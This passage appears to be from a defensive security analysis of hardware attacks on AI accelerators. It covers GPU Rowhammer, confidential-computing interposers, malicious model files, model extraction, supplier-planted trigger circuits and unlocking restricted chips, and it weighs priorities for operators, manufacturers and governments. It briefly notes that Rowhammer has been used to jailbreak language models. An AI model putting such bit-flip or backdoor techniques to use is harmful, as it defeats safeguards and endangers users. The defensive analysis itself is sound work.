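This company should plan for Rowhammer first, because GPUThor takes only about a minute on an A6000 with ECC off. The attacker could be another customer or someone who has broken into another customer's container.

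A company that runs a chatbot for schools could suffer more from an attack that makes its model answer requests it would normally refuse than from a competitor copying the weights, especially if the model is open-weight. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used Rowhammer on a GPU to jailbreak language models in this way.

Renting a whole GPU is the best first measure because it removes other customers from the GPU and usually from the driver. A company that can't afford a whole GPU should choose a provider that turns on ECC and the IOMMU. KBY Technologies recommends asking the provider in writing how it isolates tenants from the driver and how quickly it installs updates. Fixing the driver errors that GPUBreach exploits would protect the host, but not the weights in GPU memory.

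If someone shows that GPUThor can defeat ECC while other tenants are using the card, the company should stop sharing vulnerable cards altogether.

### A customer relying on confidential computing

Confidential computing is most useful against intruders who control a hypervisor but can't enter the building. The malicious code on NHN Cloud's hypervisors suggests that such intruders are a realistic threat.

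Confidential computing gives much less protection against an operator who can carry out TEE.fail, because Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from their threat models. Customers of a network where anyone can add a server should assume that the server's owner can read their data.

Data can also leak from inside the protected virtual machine. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The files exploited a format that can run code when a program loads the model, and malicious models using the same weakness were still appearing in early 2025. The AI library Keras has added a safe mode against a similar weakness, but Keras still runs vulnerable code when it loads files from older versions.

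If a customer loads a model file containing an attacker's code inside a TEE, that code can read prompts after the TEE has decrypted them. Attestation may not reveal the problem, because the attestation report may cover only the software the virtual machine started with. Customers of a reputable cloud should therefore check the signatures on model files and limit the virtual machine's outgoing connections before spending money on defenses against interposers.

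If TEE.fail worked without physical access, every remote administrator would be as dangerous as an operator with an interposer. Conversely, a CPU that produced different ciphertext on every write and detected when old data had been put back in memory would remove the main reason to distrust the data center.

### A maker that ships its model in a device

Guards and access logs can't stop a thief who has bought the product, so the manufacturer has to secure the device's startup checks, test connections and model file first.

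The model file is also on the manufacturer's development machines and update servers. A competitor who hires away an engineer or breaks into a server may not need to buy a device. If the manufacturer sends out unencrypted updates, anyone who downloads one has the model.

Even a perfectly protected chip has to output answers, and an attacker can use them to build a copy of the model. Smith and Ingram describe this attack, called model extraction. A camera that classifies 30 images per second can label about 2.6 million images a day (30 × 86,400), and the attacker can train a new network on those labels. The copy would probably be less accurate than the original. Manufacturers can make copying harder by showing only the final decision instead of a confidence score for every category, but an attacker who owns the device can run it for as long as necessary.

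A manufacturer need not plan for attackers copying all the weights from a chip's emissions while these other routes are open. Once it has closed them, it should reconsider BarraCUDA and similar attacks, or sooner if researchers recover an entire commercial network within days.

### People whose safety depends on a device

Passengers and patients can't inspect an AI accelerator or choose its supplier, so they depend on manufacturers and regulators for protection. The most dangerous attacker is someone who can exploit a software flaw in thousands of devices at once. A mechanic could endanger one car with a voltage glitch, but would have simpler ways to hurt its driver.

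Hardware attacks matter more as preparation for remote ones, because they can expose a device's code, as the Tesla glitch did. Manufacturers should assume attackers will read the code, and make sure they can fix flaws quickly with signed updates.

Sabotage by a supplier is also harder to rule out for these devices than for a data center. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on custom accelerators for edge devices and explicitly excludes general-purpose GPUs. The attack requires access to both the model and the hardware, which a company provides when it pays an outside firm to fit its network onto a custom chip. The paper describes circuits that could stay inactive for months, or until a vehicle meets certain weather, and then cause a failure that would look like a random fault.

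A second accelerator from a different supplier can catch such a failure. If random faults independently cause an error in one of every million decisions on each chip, both chips will be wrong at the same time about once in a trillion decisions (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶). But two copies of a sabotaged chip would respond to the same trigger and agree on the wrong answer. The device also needs a safe response to a disagreement, such as slowing the car down.

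Doubling the hardware costs money, and the evidence for sabotage comes from a research design rather than a product. The extra chip would be a waste in a vacuum cleaner, but it is easier to justify in a driverless car or a surgical robot because it also catches ordinary faults. Finding a hidden circuit in an accelerator already on sale would justify the extra chip in many more devices.

### A chipmaker or government relying on built-in limits

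A chipmaker should plan for an attacker who owns the chip, can ruin spares while practicing, and can publish the method when it works. NVIDIA's CMP 170HX mining card is a severe example. Krohn reports that the software unlock restored the card's full computing speed, about 200 trillion operations per second, and most of its memory. The GA100 glitch later removed most of the remaining limits.

NVIDIA's restrictions lasted about five years, from the card's launch in 2021 to 2026. That may be long enough to keep a cheap product from competing with an expensive one, but it might not be long enough for an agreement between governments. The restrictions could also be weaker than five years suggests, since few people may have tried to remove them before AI made the memory so valuable.

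An employee who leaked a signing key could let owners load altered firmware on every chip that accepts the key. Chipmakers should guard those keys at least as carefully as the chips' circuits. Governments also have to plan for buyers who avoid the limit by getting unrestricted chips through a front company.

If the chipmaker can't leave the restricted hardware out of the chip, it should pay outside teams to attack the limit before the chip goes on sale, while the design can still change. A government should combine the limit with inspections or records of where the chips are. It could rely more on the limit if well-equipped teams with plenty of chips and a large reward on offer had failed to remove it for several years.

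### Hardware attacks outside research

The owners who unlocked their mining cards by glitching them carried out a real hardware-level attack, but only on their own property. There seems to be no public report of a criminal or a government using Rowhammer, power measurements or an interposer against someone else's AI accelerator.

Surveys of the field are consistent with this. Smith and Ingram cite real incidents when they discuss malicious packages and model files, but only academic work when they discuss hardware. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed widespread incidents involving AI accelerators, though they cite documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and in modules that secure a computer's startup.

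How much this lack of reports proves depends on how often victims notice an attack and make it public. Suppose N attacks take place, and each has an independent chance q of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is

(1 − q)ᴺ.

If q, the chance that any one attack is discovered, is 50%, ten attacks would all stay hidden 0.1% of the time. If q is 5%, they would all stay hidden 60% of the time, and it would take 59 attacks to bring that chance below 5%.

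The value of q is very different for different attacks.

| Attack | What the victim might notice |
|---|---|
| Timing by a co-tenant | Almost nothing, because the spy's program looks like an ordinary job |
| Rowhammer with ECC off | Wrong answers, which may stop when someone reloads the model |
| Rowhammer with ECC on | Many corrected errors, and sometimes a crash |
| Interposer in a server | An unexplained shutdown or visit, unless the operator is the attacker |
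| Copying a model from a purchased device | Nothing, because the work happens in the attacker's own laboratory |
| Hidden circuit from a supplier | Rare errors that look like random faults |

The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence that attackers aren't routinely crashing GPUs with Rowhammer, but almost no evidence about whether competitors are copying models from cameras.

Investigators could also mistake a hardware attack for a software one. GPUBreach ends by exploiting the driver, so an investigator who found only that last step might report a driver flaw. Nothing published about the NHN Cloud breach suggests that Rowhammer was involved, but NHN Cloud has released too little detail for outsiders to check.

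Hardware attacks on other people's accelerators are probably rare, because most attackers can use a stolen password instead. Operators could test this assumption by tracking the rate of memory errors, inspecting memory sockets during repairs and examining cards that fail without an obvious cause. If many operators did this and found nothing, the lack of reported attacks would be much stronger evidence that they are rare.

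### Whether to secure software or hardware first

Those who favor spending on software and staff first can cite many real incidents. AISI's result suggests that breaking into a company's network may now cost a few hundred dollars. Software defenses are also quick to install, and many make hardware attacks harder. For example, GPUThor requires permission to run code on the victim's card, and TEE.fail requires control of the host's operating system.

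The argument for hardening hardware early is that mistakes in a chip last for years. Suppose a chip takes three years to design and stays in service for another five. A weakness in a design that starts in late 2026 would still be in use in 2034. If the chance that someone turns the weakness into a practical attack is 10% per year, the chance over eight years is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%.

These figures are only assumptions, but they show why a risk that an operator can ignore in next year's budget may be serious for a chip designer. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their software. If they succeed, some attackers will have more reason to target hardware that nobody can patch.

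ECC on workstation cards can be used to argue both for and against designing more protection into hardware from the start. NVIDIA had recommended ECC against Rowhammer for a year, TechRadar notes, when GPUThor defeated it. Owners of vulnerable cards can't replace the memory, which is a reason to design better protection from the start. But ECC was itself a hardware defense, and it slowed cards and reduced their available memory. A designer who prepares for the wrong attack can leave users with such drawbacks for years without making anyone much safer.

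The case for early hardening is strongest where designers already know what the attack looks like, as with Rowhammer and interposers. Hidden circuits are harder to plan for because there is no known example in a commercial AI accelerator.

Operators and chipmakers should set different priorities because they control different things. An operator can't redesign a memory chip, so most of its security budget should go to logins, updates and staff access. The company using shared A6000 cards is an exception because it may need to change its hardware now. Chipmakers should fix known hardware weaknesses in their next design, even if no criminal has used them yet.

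Operators have the most influence over hardware just before they buy it. They can ask the vendor how many bit flips the error correction withstands, whether anyone outside the vendor has tested the memory against Rowhammer, and what the vendor will do if a flaw cannot be patched.
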